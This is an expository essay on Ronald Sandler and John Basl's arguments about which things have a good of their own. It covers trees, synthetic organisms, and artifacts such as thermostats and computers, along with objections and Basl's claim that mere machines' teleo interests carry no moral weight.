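# Ronald Sandler on the moral status of artificial and AI systems

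## What does it mean to say that something has a good of its own?

Ronald Sandler is a philosopher of the environment and of technology whose work bears on moral status, or which things matter in moral deliberation and why. According to Northeastern University's profile, *Ronald Sandler*, he is a professor of philosophy who directs the university's Ethics Institute and works on environmental ethics, emerging technologies, ethical theory and Spinoza. His book *Character and Environment* (2007) set out an environmental ethics of virtue, and *The Ethics of Species* (2012) dealt with preserving, altering and creating species. In 2013, Sandler and John Basl, a philosopher who has also written on the welfare of AI systems, argued that if a tree has a good of its own because its parts serve ends, then so does nearly every artifact, including computers. They did not conclude that computers matter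 morally, which is a separate claim. The concepts behind this distinction come mostly from environmental ethics, where philosophers had been arguing about trees since the 1970s.

A thing has a good of its own if it can be benefited or harmed independently of anyone else's good. A plant has a good of its own because pouring acid on it makes the plant itself worse off. On the usual view, a laptop does not, because dropping it harms only its owner, who loses some money and perhaps some photographs. Whatever is good for a thing in this way is one of its interests, and its interests together make up its welfare, which is how well or badly things go for it.

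The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster connected these non-moral ideas to morality in 1978, when he wrote about what it takes to be "morally considerable". Sandler and Basl use the term in a technical sense, in which an entity is morally considerable if it has interests and those interests are morally relevant, meaning that moral agents ought to take them into account when they deliberate. Attfield (1995), in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, explains that Goodpaster started from interests because doing good and avoiding harm are central to ethics, as people on most sides agree, so it matters which things can receive good or harm.

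The second condition is separate from the first. Someone may grant that a cholera bacterium does well in warm brackish water and badly in chlorine, yet deny that this gives anyone any reason to spare it. That person denies that the bacterium is morally considerable. Someone who thinks the bacterium's good counts, but far less than a sick child's, does not deny this, because considerability leaves open how much an interest weighs.

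### Having an interest and taking an interest

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, holds that only sentient things can have interests. On his view, a thing without sentience is not aware of itself, so it cannot care, even minimally, about how it fares.

Sandler and Basl reply, as Paul Taylor and Gary Varner both did in defence of plants, that the word "interest" has two uses. To *take* an interest in something is to have an attitude toward it, such as a desire or a worry, and that requires a mind. But a thing *has* an interest in whatever is good for it. A sugar maple takes no interest in sunlight or acid rain, yet sunlight is good for it and acid rain is bad for it, even if nobody cares about the tree, profits from it or knows that it exists. Even if taking an interest requires a mind, it doesn't follow that having an interest does.

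The reply correctly shows a gap in Singer's inference, but it does not show that maples have interests, and a sentientist can try to close the gap. A newborn has an interest in a vaccine it knows nothing about, but perhaps only because it is the kind of being that would feel the fever the vaccine prevents. On this view, a subject does not need an attitude toward each thing that is good for it, but it does need the capacity to feel something, which a maple lacks. Anyone who says that plants have interests therefore still has to explain where those interests come from.

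Sentientism is the view that only beings able to suffer or enjoy are morally considerable, while biocentrism extends moral considerability to all living things. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation*, a 2025 paper, defines biocentrism as the view that all living beings have intrinsic value and that people therefore have direct moral obligations toward them. Goodpaster, Taylor and Varner take the biocentric side, and Singer and Joel Feinberg take the sentientist side, though Feinberg conceded that plants have interests in an attenuated sense. According to *The ethics of species extinctions* (Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023), Feinberg held that only individuals with interests can have rights, and concluded that people owe the duty to protect endangered species to future humans and not to the species.

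Some biocentrists have argued from a case instead of a theory. Wienhues and colleagues trace the case to Richard Sylvan, who in 1973 imagined the last person on earth destroying every living thing within reach, painlessly if need be. The destruction seems wrong even though no other human being remains to suffer the loss. Robin Attfield reworked the case to argue that trees have morally relevant interests, but it is weaker evidence for that than it looks. John Passmore regarded the wanton eradication of species as vandalism, and one can condemn vandalism without supposing that the damaged object has interests. In virtue ethics, the fault may lie in the last person's character rather than in any wrong to the trees.

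The biocentrist needs a non-arbitrary explanation of why acid rain is bad for maples. Anyone can assert that sunlight is good for a maple, but they could as easily assert that becoming a dining table is good for it. Unless something about the tree rules out the table, claims about its good are arbitrary. With a person or a dog, wants and likes can often rule out such claims. But maples have no wants or likes, so when acid rain strips a maple's leaves in late summer, we can't say this is bad for the tree because it dislikes losing them before autumn.

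The tree's good also cannot reduce to ours. If acid rain were bad only because people enjoy the foliage and want it to last into October, it would be bad for those people and not for the maple. The maple would then be like the laptop, since damage to it would harm only someone else.

Together, the two demands mean that a tree's good cannot depend on attitudes, whether the tree's or an onlooker's. Taylor and Varner instead based an organism's good on how it works, as an internally organised system directed toward ends. According to Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Varner was the first to use a particular theory of biological function for this purpose. On that theory, a part has an end because selection favoured it for what it does. Sandler and Basl build on the same idea.

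### Kinds of value

Saying that a maple matters can mean several things, and only one of them concerns the maple's own good. Sandler (2012) sorts these meanings into types of value in *The value of species*, the second chapter of *The Ethics of Species*. He warns that this is one possible typology and that a single thing may have more than one type of value. The broadest division is between instrumental and final value.

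Instrumental value, which Sandler also calls "usefulness value", is the value something has as a means to an end. It depends on the goals or ends of others, who need not be human. A maple has instrumental value for a farmer who taps it for syrup and for a squirrel that nests in it. The same thing can therefore have great instrumental value for one party and none for another, which is why people can sell things they no longer want at yard sales. Sandler also gives the example of acidic soil, which helps blueberry bushes flourish but does not help tetras, a kind of fish.

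Something has final value if it is valuable as an end. Final value is subjective when it exists because somebody values the thing for its own sake rather than for its usefulness. A maple planted by a grandparent has this kind of value if the family cherishes it and would still cherish it if it never gave shade or syrup. The tree would lose this value if everyone stopped caring about it. Objective final value is supposed to exist whether or not anybody values the thing, and Sandler's *The Ethics of Species* divides it into natural historical value and inherent worth.

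Natural value comes from a thing's independence from humans and, in the historical version, from its connection to evolutionary processes that ran without humans. In *Climate Change and Ecosystem Management*, an article on nature reserves, Sandler (2013) treats naturalness as independence from human impacts and says that reserves protect natural value because they are comparatively free of human design and control. A maple in an old forest would have more natural value than one from a nursery. Sandler doubts that the idea matters much for species, and at the end of the 2012 book he denies that they have objective natural historical value.

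Inherent worth is the kind of value that depends on having a good of one's own. In the *Conclusion* (2012) of the same book, Sandler describes it as "interest-based objective final value", which is equivalent to moral considerability in the sense above. Only things with interests can have it. A lack of light can be bad for a maple, but it is much less clear that anything can be bad for the species apart from its members. Sandler denies inherent worth to species but grants it to every individual living thing, including nonsentient ones. Sandler is therefore a biocentrist, but one who holds that inherent worth alone does not determine moral status, which also depends on a thing's capacities and relationships and on features of the human form of life.

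Philosophers use the phrase "intrinsic value" for different parts of this scheme. The abstract of Sandler's *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?* (2012) uses it as a synonym for non-instrumental value. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* (Zhang, Chen and Liao, 2025), which borrows Sandler's scheme for synthetic biology, divides intrinsic value into subjective value, objective value and inherent worth. It therefore treats inherent worth as separate from objective value, whereas the book places it under objective value. The labels matter little as long as it is clear what each value depends on: somebody's use for the thing, somebody's attitude to it, its history, or its own interests. A treasured heirloom watch may have a great deal of non-instrumental value, but that doesn't tell us whether anything is good or bad for the watch.

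### Organisms that are also artifacts

For a long time, environmental philosophers could leave artifacts out of discussions about what has a good of its own. Katz (1993) argued in *Artefacts and Functions* that artifacts have functions and natural entities do not, so people evaluate artifacts solely by their use but can appreciate natural entities for their independent existence. Basl calls a broader version of this assumption, that organisms, unlike artifacts, have goods of their own that call for moral consideration, a "central dogma of environmental ethics."

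Katz held that artifacts have functions and natural things do not, whereas Varner explained the interests of trees by the functions of their parts. If Varner is right, having functions does not show that something is a mere tool. But as long as every organism came from nature and every artifact was lifeless, nobody had to say whether organisms have a good of their own because they are alive or because they came from nature.

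Synthetic biology separates the two. A synthetic organism is both an organism and an artifact, because it is a living thing that people design and build. Some researchers modify existing life. In 2006 Jay Keasling and colleagues engineered yeast to make a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin, and in 2010 Craig Venter's team ran a bacterial cell on a genome they had synthesised chemically. Others start from nonliving materials, like the Harvard group that assembled simple protocells out of fatty molecules. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, nobody could build a whole organism from scratch, so part of the philosophical discussion is about things that do not exist yet.

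Synthetic organisms are a direct problem for anyone who bases the value of living things on their naturalness. Preston (2008), in *Synthetic biology*, argued that they break with descent through modification, a core principle of Darwinian natural selection, and so have no causal connection to historical evolutionary processes. That seems too strong for Venter's cell, whose genome copied a natural one, but fairer for a protocell. Even where the argument holds, it counts only against the cell's natural value and doesn't settle whether nutrients are good for the cell.

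In *Artifactual species*, Sandler (2012) asks, for each kind of value, whether being an artifact makes a difference to it. If it makes none, then creating new organisms raises no special ethical concern, and people should judge each project by its risks and benefits, as they would any other technology. Sandler leans that way in the preface to *The Ethics of Species* (2012), where he writes that species "are not sacred" and that it is sometimes permissible to invent new ones. He also claims in the book that all individual living things, expressly including artifactual ones, have inherent worth.

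People who use the scheme disagree about whether synthetic organisms have inherent worth. Mark Bedau and Ben Larson concluded in 2013 that synthetic life has inherent worth because, like natural life, it has interests and needs. Zhang and colleagues object that engineered microorganisms have biological goods but no inherent worth, which they reserve for synthetic plants and anything more complex. In Goodpaster's terms, they think the microbes meet the first condition but not the second. Both sides accept that a thing made by people can have a good of its own.

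A thought experiment by the philosopher Sune Holm shows why that agreement is awkward for the dogma. Holm imagines Arto, an organism that people have built solely to sustain itself and reproduce. Arto has a membrane that works as a filter, and presumably it is bad for Arto if the membrane fails. But on Varner's theory, as Holm and Basl both read it, only products of natural selection have interests, so nothing is bad for Arto. One could accept this result and say that acid harms a natural bacterium but not its synthetic twin, even though it dissolves both. Or one could grant that Arto has a good of its own. In that case, being designed does not prevent a thing from having such a good, and anyone who wants to deny one to thermostats and laptops needs another reason.

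## Why do Sandler and Basl say that artifacts have a good of their own?

In a 2013 paper, Sandler and Basl looked for a reason to say that organisms have a good of their own but artifacts do not, and they did not find one. The best explanation they knew of for why a maple has a good of its own also applies to thermostats. They conclude that if this explanation is right, nearly every artifact has a good of its own. If it is wrong, they know of no other way to show that a maple has one.

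### Selection and ends

Naturalists before Darwin wrote freely about the purposes of leaves and hearts. Sandler and Basl think natural selection justifies such talk, even though selection itself has no purposes. Nectar, for example, attracts insects, which carry a flower's pollen to other flowers. Plants with nectar therefore left more descendants than plants without it, and that is why today's plants have it. In that sense, attracting pollinators is nectar's end, or purpose, and not just something it happens to do.

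This is the etiological account of teleology, on which a thing has ends because of the process that selected its parts. It goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z is a consequence of X's being there. McShane (2019) explains in *Against etiological function accounts of interests* that Wright meant this to cover artifacts as well as organs. A heart is there because hearts pump blood, and the sweep-second hand of a watch is there because a designer thought it would make seconds easier to read.

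Philosophers of biology have other accounts of function. Robert Cummins, for instance, held that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Sandler and Basl do not reject these accounts, since they think different notions of function suit different inquiries. But they argue that only a selection history explains how a part can be there *for* something. An example from McShane helps to show why Cummins's account would not work as a basis for judging what is good for a thing. Xylem, the tissue that carries water up a tree, also contributes to the economy's capacity to make woodworkers rich. On Cummins's account, that is one of its functions too, but it would be odd to conclude that a tree does well when woodworkers get rich.

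Sandler and Basl rely on what they call the sufficiency thesis, which holds that anything organised toward ends has a good of its own, and that its ends determine what that good is. Sunlight is good for a maple because its leaves need light to function, and acid rain is bad for it because it strips the leaves. The tree's evolutionary history, not anyone's wishes, determines what the leaves are for.

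### The argument about organisms and its twin

For organisms that cannot feel anything, the whole argument goes as follows:

1. The parts and processes of these organisms are there because selection favoured what they did in the organisms' ancestors.
2. If a thing's parts and processes have a selection history, the thing is organised toward ends.
3. If a thing is organised toward ends, it has a good of its own, and its ends determine what that good is.
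4. So these organisms have a good of their own.

The argument about artifacts has the same form:

1. The parts and processes of almost all artifacts are there because people selected them for effects that serve human ends.
2. If a thing's parts and processes have a selection history, the thing is organised toward ends.
3. If a thing is organised toward ends, it has a good of its own, and its ends determine what that good is.
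4. So almost all artifacts have a good of their own.

The "almost" allows for artifacts that people make by accident. An old thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which turns on the heating. An engineer chose the strip because it bends, so the strip's end is to close the circuit, and the whole device's end is to regulate the temperature. By the sufficiency thesis, whatever helps the thermostat do this is good for it. Corrosion on the contacts is bad for it, even if nobody lives in the house anymore. Likewise, dropping a laptop harms the laptop and not only its owner.

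Sandler and Basl admit that the conclusion that artifacts have a good of their own is counterintuitive. Someone could avoid it by denying that a selection history gives a thing ends, or by denying the sufficiency thesis and naming something else that a good requires and that artifacts lack. Sandler and Basl try both options before accepting the conclusion.

### Cases against the etiological account

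The philosopher Christopher Boorse attacked Wright's formula in 1976 with two counterexamples. In one, a scientist builds a laser connected by a rubber hose to a source of chlorine gas. The scientist notices a break in the hose but inhales the escaping gas and passes out before repairing it. The break releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas. Wright's formula therefore implies that the break's function is to release gas, which is absurd.

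Sandler and Basl reply that the gas explains why the break persists, but not why it exists. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary predator that eats nectar, stops flowers from making pollen and kills every flower that has no nectar. Just after the predator arrives, nectar persists because it feeds the predator. But feeding the predator is not what nectar is for, because flowers have nectar in the first place because of pollinators.

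In Boorse's other story, a man annoyed by a barking dog kicks it and breaks its leg to cause it pain. The fracture causes pain and exists because the man wanted it to cause pain, but surely causing pain is not its function. Sandler and Basl answer that a thing can function *as* something without having that function. A laptop used to hold a door open functions as a doorstop, but holding doors open is not its function.

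This seems right about laptops, but Sandler and Basl don't explain how intentions and actions combine to give an artifact its ends, and they say they know of no worked-out account. They also concede that a fracture could have the purpose of causing pain if researchers broke dogs' legs to scan their brains. A part of the dog would then have an end that is plainly bad for the dog.

Another objection involves a flower that pops into existence by pure chance, with no ancestors and no designer, but is identical to an ordinary flower in every internal respect. It makes nectar and absorbs sunlight as the ordinary one does. But because it has no selection history, the etiological account implies that it has no ends and that nothing is good or bad for it. Most people would expect two identical things in the same surroundings either both to have a good of their own or both to lack one. One might also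 expect them to have the same good. Yet on the etiological account, even a synthetic bacterium could have a different good from its natural twin, if its designers chose its parts for different effects from those that natural selection favoured in the twin.

Sandler and Basl accept these results. They grant that the expectation is intuitive, but reply that it is also intuitive that acid rain is bad for maples, and that only the etiological account explains why. In the 2012 reply to Holm, Basl uses an example to try to make the result easier to accept. Someone looking for a tool in a box of gears throws some parts aside, and by luck they fall together into an exact duplicate of a clock. On Basl's view, the duplicate is not a clock, and failing to wind it does not frustrate any end. Basl adds that a dog formed by chance would still have psychological interests, so the account does not imply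 that torturing it would be fine.

The clock example is persuasive, but perhaps only because everyone already thinks a clock's purpose comes from people. Someone could accept the example and still think acid is bad for the instant flower. Attfield held this view in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, where he called it indefensible to deny interests to a spontaneously generated organism when an evolved one with the same structure and behaviour has them. Sandler and Basl's answer depends heavily on the lack of a better explanation of what is good for plants.

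### What organisms have and artifacts lack

If the etiological account is right, anyone who denies that artifacts have a good of their own must show that having a good requires something besides having ends. The obvious candidate is life. Sandler and Basl ask why life should make the difference, since merely asserting that it does begs the question. Biocentrists usually answer that living things are internally organised and directed toward goals, but artifacts are too.

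Some artifacts are dynamic in ways similar to organisms, which metabolise, respond to disturbances and repair themselves. A computer draws on an outside supply of energy, speeds up its fan when the processor gets hot and quarantines infected files. Requiring this kind of activity for having a good of one's own would exclude chairs and coffee mugs, but not phones, cars or thermostats. Sandler and Basl add that living things might have evolved without self-repair if it had brought no advantage. Metabolism would then be the remaining difference, but it may be only a minimal condition for being alive, so appealing to it would again assume that life is what matters.

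Natural origin also seems irrelevant to whether something has a good of its own. Suppose biologists strip an organism's genome down to the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Taking away its nutrients would make it less able to do any of these things, and that seems to be all we need to know to say that this is bad for it, whether nature or a laboratory produced it.

Taylor offered a subtler answer, that an organism's goals are its own while a machine's goals derive from ours. Sandler and Basl distinguish two things this could mean. The first is that we have to mention other beings to *explain* a machine's ends. A clock's parts, for example, have their ends because of what the clockmaker intended. But we also have to mention other beings to explain an organism's ends. Poison ivy produces its toxin because the toxin discouraged animals from eating its ancestors.

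Unlike natural selection, the clockmaker had a goal in mind. To address this difference, Sandler and Basl imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to give their child a desire to be a musician. The parents' intentions explain the desire, but the child wants to play, so the goal is the child's own. Sandler and Basl argue that to think otherwise is to confuse where a goal came from with whose goal it is. The example is weaker support for their claim about clocks than for their claim about children, because the child's goal is the child's own as a desire, and a clock has no desires that could make a goal its own in that way.

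Taylor's claim could also mean that artifacts exist for others to *use*. Sandler and Basl reply that people bred some dogs to catch rats and others to herd sheep, yet a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as for its owner. Similarly, people bred blueberry bushes for better fruit, but alkaline soil is bad for the bushes themselves because it slows their growth and makes them less resistant to disease. An opponent may say that the case is different for nonliving things, but that argument again depends on whether a thing is alive, not on whether it exists for use. Sandler and Basl also think it doesn't matter if people make the thing from scratch, because whether it has a good of its own depends on how it is organised, not on why anyone made it.

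After rejecting all these differences, Sandler and Basl try to make the conclusion seem less strange. People already say that water is bad for electronics, and perhaps they mean it literally. Sandler and Basl suggest that even in a world without humans, sitting in water would be bad for cast-iron pans and catching fire would be bad for computers. They also suspect that people resist the idea mainly for fear of having to take the good of pans into account, but that obligation does not follow from a pan's having a good.

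### Running the argument backwards

Critics of biocentrism had compared plants with machines long before 2013, but they did so to argue that plants have no interests. Feinberg held that a plant needs water only in the sense that a car needs petrol, and that meeting the need serves neither the plant's own good nor the car's. Steve Sapontzis said that oiling a tractor is in the farmer's interest, not the tractor's. These critics considered it absurd that a tractor could have interests, so any argument implying that it does must be flawed and cannot establish that wheat has interests either.

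Both sides can accept that if selected functions are enough to give a maple a good, they are enough for a tractor. They disagree about which is more certain, that acid rain is bad for the maple or that rust is not bad for the tractor. Sandler and Basl's argument does not settle that. Replying that a tractor's interests may not matter morally does not help much either because, as Moosavi points out in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* (2024), it is counterintuitive to ascribe interests to artifacts at all, whatever their moral weight.

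### Self-maintenance instead of selection

Holm used Arto, the artificial organism with the filtering membrane, to argue for a different basis for interests. On his organisational account, an organism has an interest in whatever contributes to its self-maintenance. An organism maintains itself when its own activity keeps up some of the conditions it needs to exist. Arto's membrane lets in material that Arto uses to repair the membrane, so a tear in the membrane is bad for Arto, whatever its history. By the same reasoning, the instant flower has a good of its own.

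Basl answered that Arto is no reason to abandon selection. In his view, Varner's only mistake was requiring *natural* selection. Arto's designers chose a membrane that filters, so filtering is the membrane's end. Basl also argued that Holm's account does not exclude artifacts in principle, since it would be arbitrary to count self-maintenance only in living things. The account also includes many other things that maintain themselves, such as hurricanes and candle flames, which melt and vaporise their wax and draw in fresh oxygen. Holm was willing to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests, but Basl regards a hurricane as a paradigm of something that has no ends.

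The two accounts still differ about ordinary artifacts, because Holm thought that no artifact so far maintains itself in the required way, though complex robots might one day. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) later challenged Sandler and Basl for relying on selection. The organisational account also has a problem. McShane asks why only things that maintain themselves should be open to harm, when we usually think that people who depend entirely on others have stronger interests. So Holm's account is not clearly better, but it weakens Sandler and Basl's claim that without selection we could only speculate about what is good for a tree.

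### Who benefits from an end?

McShane also argues that selection is a poor guide to what is good for a thing. A plant's ancestors might have lived in a warm, moist climate, where the pores in their leaves kept them cool by releasing a lot of water. If the climate turns cool and dry, releasing that much water may kill the plant, even though selection favoured doing so. Artifacts raise a similar problem. A designer could build a car with a button whose purpose is to blow the car up, but exploding is bad for a car if anything is.

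Basl answers cases like the plant's by saying that ends are nested. The pores release water to keep the plant at a suitable temperature, and they do that to help it survive. One can then say that the plant's survival takes priority. McShane objects that even this version cannot count a brand-new mutation as good for a plant, since there was no past selection for it. That objection seems too strong, because in a 2019 book Basl counts anything that promotes one of an organism's ends as good for it, and a new mutation can promote an old end such as survival. The exploding car is a harder case, because its designer may have wanted the explosion more than anything else the car does.

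Moosavi doubts that a selection history gives a thing ends at all, and borrows two examples from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In the first, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but the stick is not there in order to make backwash. Sandler and Basl could answer this as they answered the leaking hose example, since the backwash does not explain how the stick got there. The second example, clay crystals, is harder to dismiss. The crystals replicate, and Bedau argued that populations of them can meet the conditions for natural selection, yet nobody thinks that crystals have ends.

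Moosavi argues that even if selection gives things ends, it doesn't follow that a thing benefits when its ends are met. A heart has the end of pumping blood, but it is the animal that benefits. This is a direct problem for the sufficiency thesis. A heart's valves and chambers have their own selection histories, so the heart is organised toward ends, and the thesis implies that it has a good of its own, separate from the animal's. If it has no such good, then being organised toward ends is not enough to give a thing a good of its own.

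Moosavi proposes to start from the beneficiary instead. On the account of function that Bedau and others defend, saying that a part has a function already assumes that its working is good for someone or something. The beneficiary is the animal in the case of a heart, and us in the case of a car. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. But a tree's roots would have their function even if no human or other outsider gained anything from the tree, so the beneficiary must be the tree itself.

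This gives Taylor's word "derivative" a meaning that Sandler and Basl did not consider. They asked whether people's intentions explain an artifact's ends, and whether people made the artifact for use. Moosavi claims that without some connection to human ends, nothing a car does would count as its function. If a car came into existence in a world that had never contained people, it could not fail at anything. A Merino sheep, by contrast, has the end of producing wool only because of us, but it also has ends, such as staying alive, that do not depend on us.

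Moosavi acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. It depends on an account of function that many philosophers of biology reject because they do not want to build value into biology. It also cannot show from the facts alone which things have interests. It can only show that anyone who already believes roots have functions in this value-laden sense must accept that the tree has a good of its own, so a sentientist can avoid that conclusion by denying that roots have such functions.

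These objections weaken Sandler and Basl's conclusion more than their comparison of maples with thermostats. On the etiological account, none of the differences they examined explains why a maple would have a good and a thermostat would not. The weak point is the inference from selection to benefit, because it uses "end" in two senses. If an end is whatever selection favoured, then maples and thermostats have ends, but clay crystals may have them too, and it doesn't follow that reaching an end benefits any of them. If reaching an end must benefit the thing that has it, then the sufficiency thesis is plausible, but a selection history no longer shows that a thing has ends. Both versions of the argument rely on this inference, so if it fails, they give no reason to think that a thermostat has a good, and a different argument is needed to show that a maple does.

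## Does a good of its own give an artifact moral status?

Even if the inference from ends to benefit holds, and rust is bad for a thermostat, it doesn't follow that anyone should protect the thermostat for its own sake. Sandler and Basl argued only that artifacts have interests, not that these interests count morally.

At the end of their 2013 paper, Sandler and Basl write that having a good of one's own is necessary for moral considerability but not sufficient, a point that Taylor, John O'Neill and Sandler himself had made before. They add that the good of artifacts might make a "weaker (or no) claim on us" than the good of plants and other non-sentient organisms. If the claim is weak, someone who smashes a working thermostat for no reason wrongs it slightly, whereas if there is no claim, nobody can wrong a thermostat at all. Sandler and Basl set the matter aside as beyond the scope of the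 paper, so any answer has to come from what each of them wrote elsewhere.

### Sandler's grounds for inherent worth

Sandler gives inherent worth, his other name for moral considerability, a place in *Character and Environment*, his 2007 book on environmental virtue. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that good character traits mostly contribute to human flourishing, but that people should also respect goods that do nothing for humans, such as the survival of a remote species. On this view, some environmental virtues aim at the welfare of nonhuman things, and a maple's good can be a reason for someone to act even if no human benefits.

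Sandler denies inherent worth to species and ecosystems because he thinks they have no good of their own. In *The Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens*, Sandler and Judith Crane (2006) reconstruct an argument for the opposite view. According to this argument, a species is a living individual spread out over space and time. Every living thing has an interest in whatever helps it function coherently, so a species has interests too, and these do not reduce to those of its members. Sandler replies in the 2007 book that species and ecosystems are not integrated enough as single beings to have a good of their own. This reply does not exclude thermostats, because their parts do work together as a unit.

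The review reports that, for individual organisms, Sandler endorses the main arguments for biocentric egalitarianism, the view that all living things have equal inherent worth. In the best-known version, Taylor argued that humans belong to the same community of life as other species, that every organism pursues its own good in its own way, and that nothing makes humans inherently superior. He thought that anyone who sees the living world this way will respect the good of each organism.

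An argument of this kind adds claims about life to the claim that organisms have a good. A thermostat has no ancestors in common with us and no place in the community Taylor describes, so a biocentrist could grant that it has a good and still deny it inherent worth. But Sandler and Basl refused to treat life as the difference between having a good and lacking one without an explanation of why life matters, and it seems fair to demand an explanation here too. Taylor's argument partly provides one, though it isn't obvious why kinship with us should decide whose good counts.

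Even when Sandler grants that something has inherent worth, he leaves open much about how people should act. He thinks sentient beings have a stronger claim on our attention because they can feel pain and pleasure. He also thinks people need not show wild animals all the compassion they show to other people and to pets. Protecting wild animals from predators and curing their diseases would be incompatible with our own flourishing, so such compassion would not be "sensitive to our form of life". The reviewer doubts that this is still egalitarian. The reviewer would not hesitate to divert a runaway train from a child toward several cows, and suspects that most people would agree. Egalitarian or not, Sandler's view allows that something, in principle even an artifact, could have inherent worth that rarely changes what anyone should do.

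### Whether being made by people lowers an organism's worth

In a 2012 article, Sandler describes two common attitudes that conflict over living artifacts. People often regard artifacts as having only instrumental value, but they often regard living things as valuable in themselves, sometimes because those things are natural. A synthetic bacterium is alive but not natural, so anyone with both attitudes has to decide which one applies.

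Sandler grants such organisms inherent worth in *The Ethics of Species*. In another 2012 article, he and Luke Simons examined the organisms' natural value, inherent worth and intrinsic value. Their conclusions largely support the organisms' value, but they cautioned that these conclusions were not a full ethical evaluation.

Sandler took a similar position on genetically modified crops in 2007. He opposed most of them because they are part of a kind of industrial farming that damages soils and depletes water, but he made an exception for golden rice, which scientists engineered to contain vitamin A to reduce childhood blindness in poor countries. He rejected the charges that all such crops disrespect nature or show hubris, though the reviewer disagrees about hubris. Sandler objected to what most of these crops do, not to the fact that people designed them.

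Basl and Sandler's chapter *Three Puzzles Regarding the Moral Status of Synthetic Organisms* (2013) again uses selection to explain what is good for an organism. In a review of Gregory Kaebnick and Thomas Murray's *Synthetic Biology and Morality*, which includes the chapter, Ananth (2014) objects that a plant's need for sunlight does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. That is true, but Sandler and Basl say the same in their other 2013 paper. Ananth writes as if the etiological account were supposed to establish inherent worth directly. It can only establish what is good for the plant, and a biocentrist needs a further argument like Taylor's to show that the plant has inherent worth.

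In the same volume, Christopher Preston argues that an organism's partly artificial origin weakens its inherent worth. Sandler and Basl grant that a synthetic organism may have little or no natural value, at least in the early generations. But inherent worth, as Sandler defines it, depends on interests. A designer's choices may affect what a bacterium's interests are, but it is harder to see why they would make those interests count for less.

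### Basl's argument about machines

This leaves open what people owe to artifacts that aren't alive. Basl (2014) takes up that question for machines in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. He calls anything morally considerable a moral patient, and distinguishes two kinds of interest it might have. Psychological interests, such as a dog's interest in avoiding pain, depend on mental capacities. Teleo interests, such as a maple's interest in sunlight, depend only on being organised toward ends. A machine that lacks the capacity for attitudes, which Basl calls a mere machine, has no psychological interests but might still have teleo interests.

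Basl's Comparable Welfare Thesis links machines to plants: "If non-sentient organisms have teleo interests, mere machines have teleo interests." Even a sentientist can accept this, because it is only a conditional. Basl then assumes that mere machines do have teleo interests, because he wants to show that people may disregard those interests anyway.

Basl mentions a quicker way to that conclusion, which he attributes to Jeff Behrends and Connie Rosati. Perhaps "oil is good for the engine" means only that oil helps the engine achieve some end. In that case oil need not make the engine better off, and a mere machine has no welfare for anyone to consider. Basl doesn't rely on this argument. He argues that teleo interests make no practical difference even if they do make up a welfare.

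Part of his reason is that people usually want machines to do what their designers built them to do, so the interests of people and machines seldom conflict. Ordinary use can be an exception, as when a driver who frequently brakes hard uses the brakes for their purpose but also wears them out. When the interests do conflict, Basl claims that our legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over teleo interests, and he defends the claim with two examples.

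A person who doesn't want children may choose sterilisation. The operation stops the reproductive organs from doing what selection favoured, so it frustrates some of that person's teleo interests, yet it is permissible. Basl expects some readers to resist because they attach special importance to reproduction. Others may reply that the operation frustrates only a few teleo interests, whereas forbidding it would frustrate a larger number of psychological ones. Another weakness of the example is that both sets of interests belong to the same person, and people may sacrifice many of their own goods that others may not take from them.

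The other example avoids these difficulties. In it, biologists could learn something important about the origins of plant life on earth by growing a million trees and then destroying them, with no harmful side effects. Basl thinks the experiment is permissible, although it frustrates an enormous number of teleo interests and the only immediate gain is satisfying human curiosity. If he is right, even a large number of teleo interests would not make it wrong to destroy the trees, and the same goes for machines. Basl concludes that "you may recycle your computers with impunity".

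But the example doesn't show that psychological interests *always* take priority over teleo interests. Suppose each tree's good has a small weight *w*, the biologists' curiosity has a weight *c*, and weights add up. The trees then outweigh the curiosity if there are more than *c*/*w* of them, which might be two million. To rule this out, Basl needs to claim either that *w* is zero or that teleo interests have a lower rank, so that no quantity of them can outweigh a legitimate psychological interest. These two claims imply the same verdict on every conflict Basl describes. They differ only when no legitimate psychological interest is at stake, since a lower-ranked interest could then still count for something.

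### Destruction for no good reason

Basl acknowledges in a note that Sandler pressed him on cases where someone destroys a million trees or computers for no good reason. That person has no legitimate interest to weigh against the teleo interests of the trees or computers, so perhaps those interests make a moral difference in such cases.

Basl replies that very few people want to do such a thing, and that in practice it would be wrong for many other reasons, such as its effects on other people. When an act is wrong for several reasons, it is hard to tell whether harm to the trees is one of them, and for practical purposes nobody needs to know. This is sensible advice, but it does not answer Sandler's objection in theory. Basl seems aware of this, since he says that current machines are not moral patients or, if they are, that we need not care about them for their own sake. He also never defines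 a "legitimate" interest, though his examples include gaining knowledge, developing new machines and improving human well-being.

Basl deals similarly with conflicts between teleo interests. A parasitic plant harms its host, and a chess computer that plays against itself must also lose. He says that such conflicts raise no moral question until an agent could do something about them, and that an agent also has psychological interests. He admits that one can imagine a spectator who doesn't care which of two chess computers wins and wonders whether to help one for its own sake. He replies that we are not in that position, since people have chess computers play each other for scientific and educational purposes.

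A committed biocentrist might deny that curiosity justifies destroying a million trees. Basl concedes he has little to say to such a person, and that any thought experiment on this subject will beg the question. So the example is mainly useful for people who already think the trees matter little, because it helps them see what follows about machines.

### The last woman on Earth

Basl went further in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019). Moosavi describes a case from that book, modelled on the story of the last man, in which the last woman on Earth is deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artifacts before she dies. Nobody else is left to own them, need them or suffer from the mess, which removes most of the reasons that complicated the earlier case. Basl thinks she has no moral obligation to spare them, and it is hard to disagree. He maintains that teleo interests are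 generally not morally significant. Since plants have interests of the same kind, he concludes that theirs are not significant either and that biocentrism is false.

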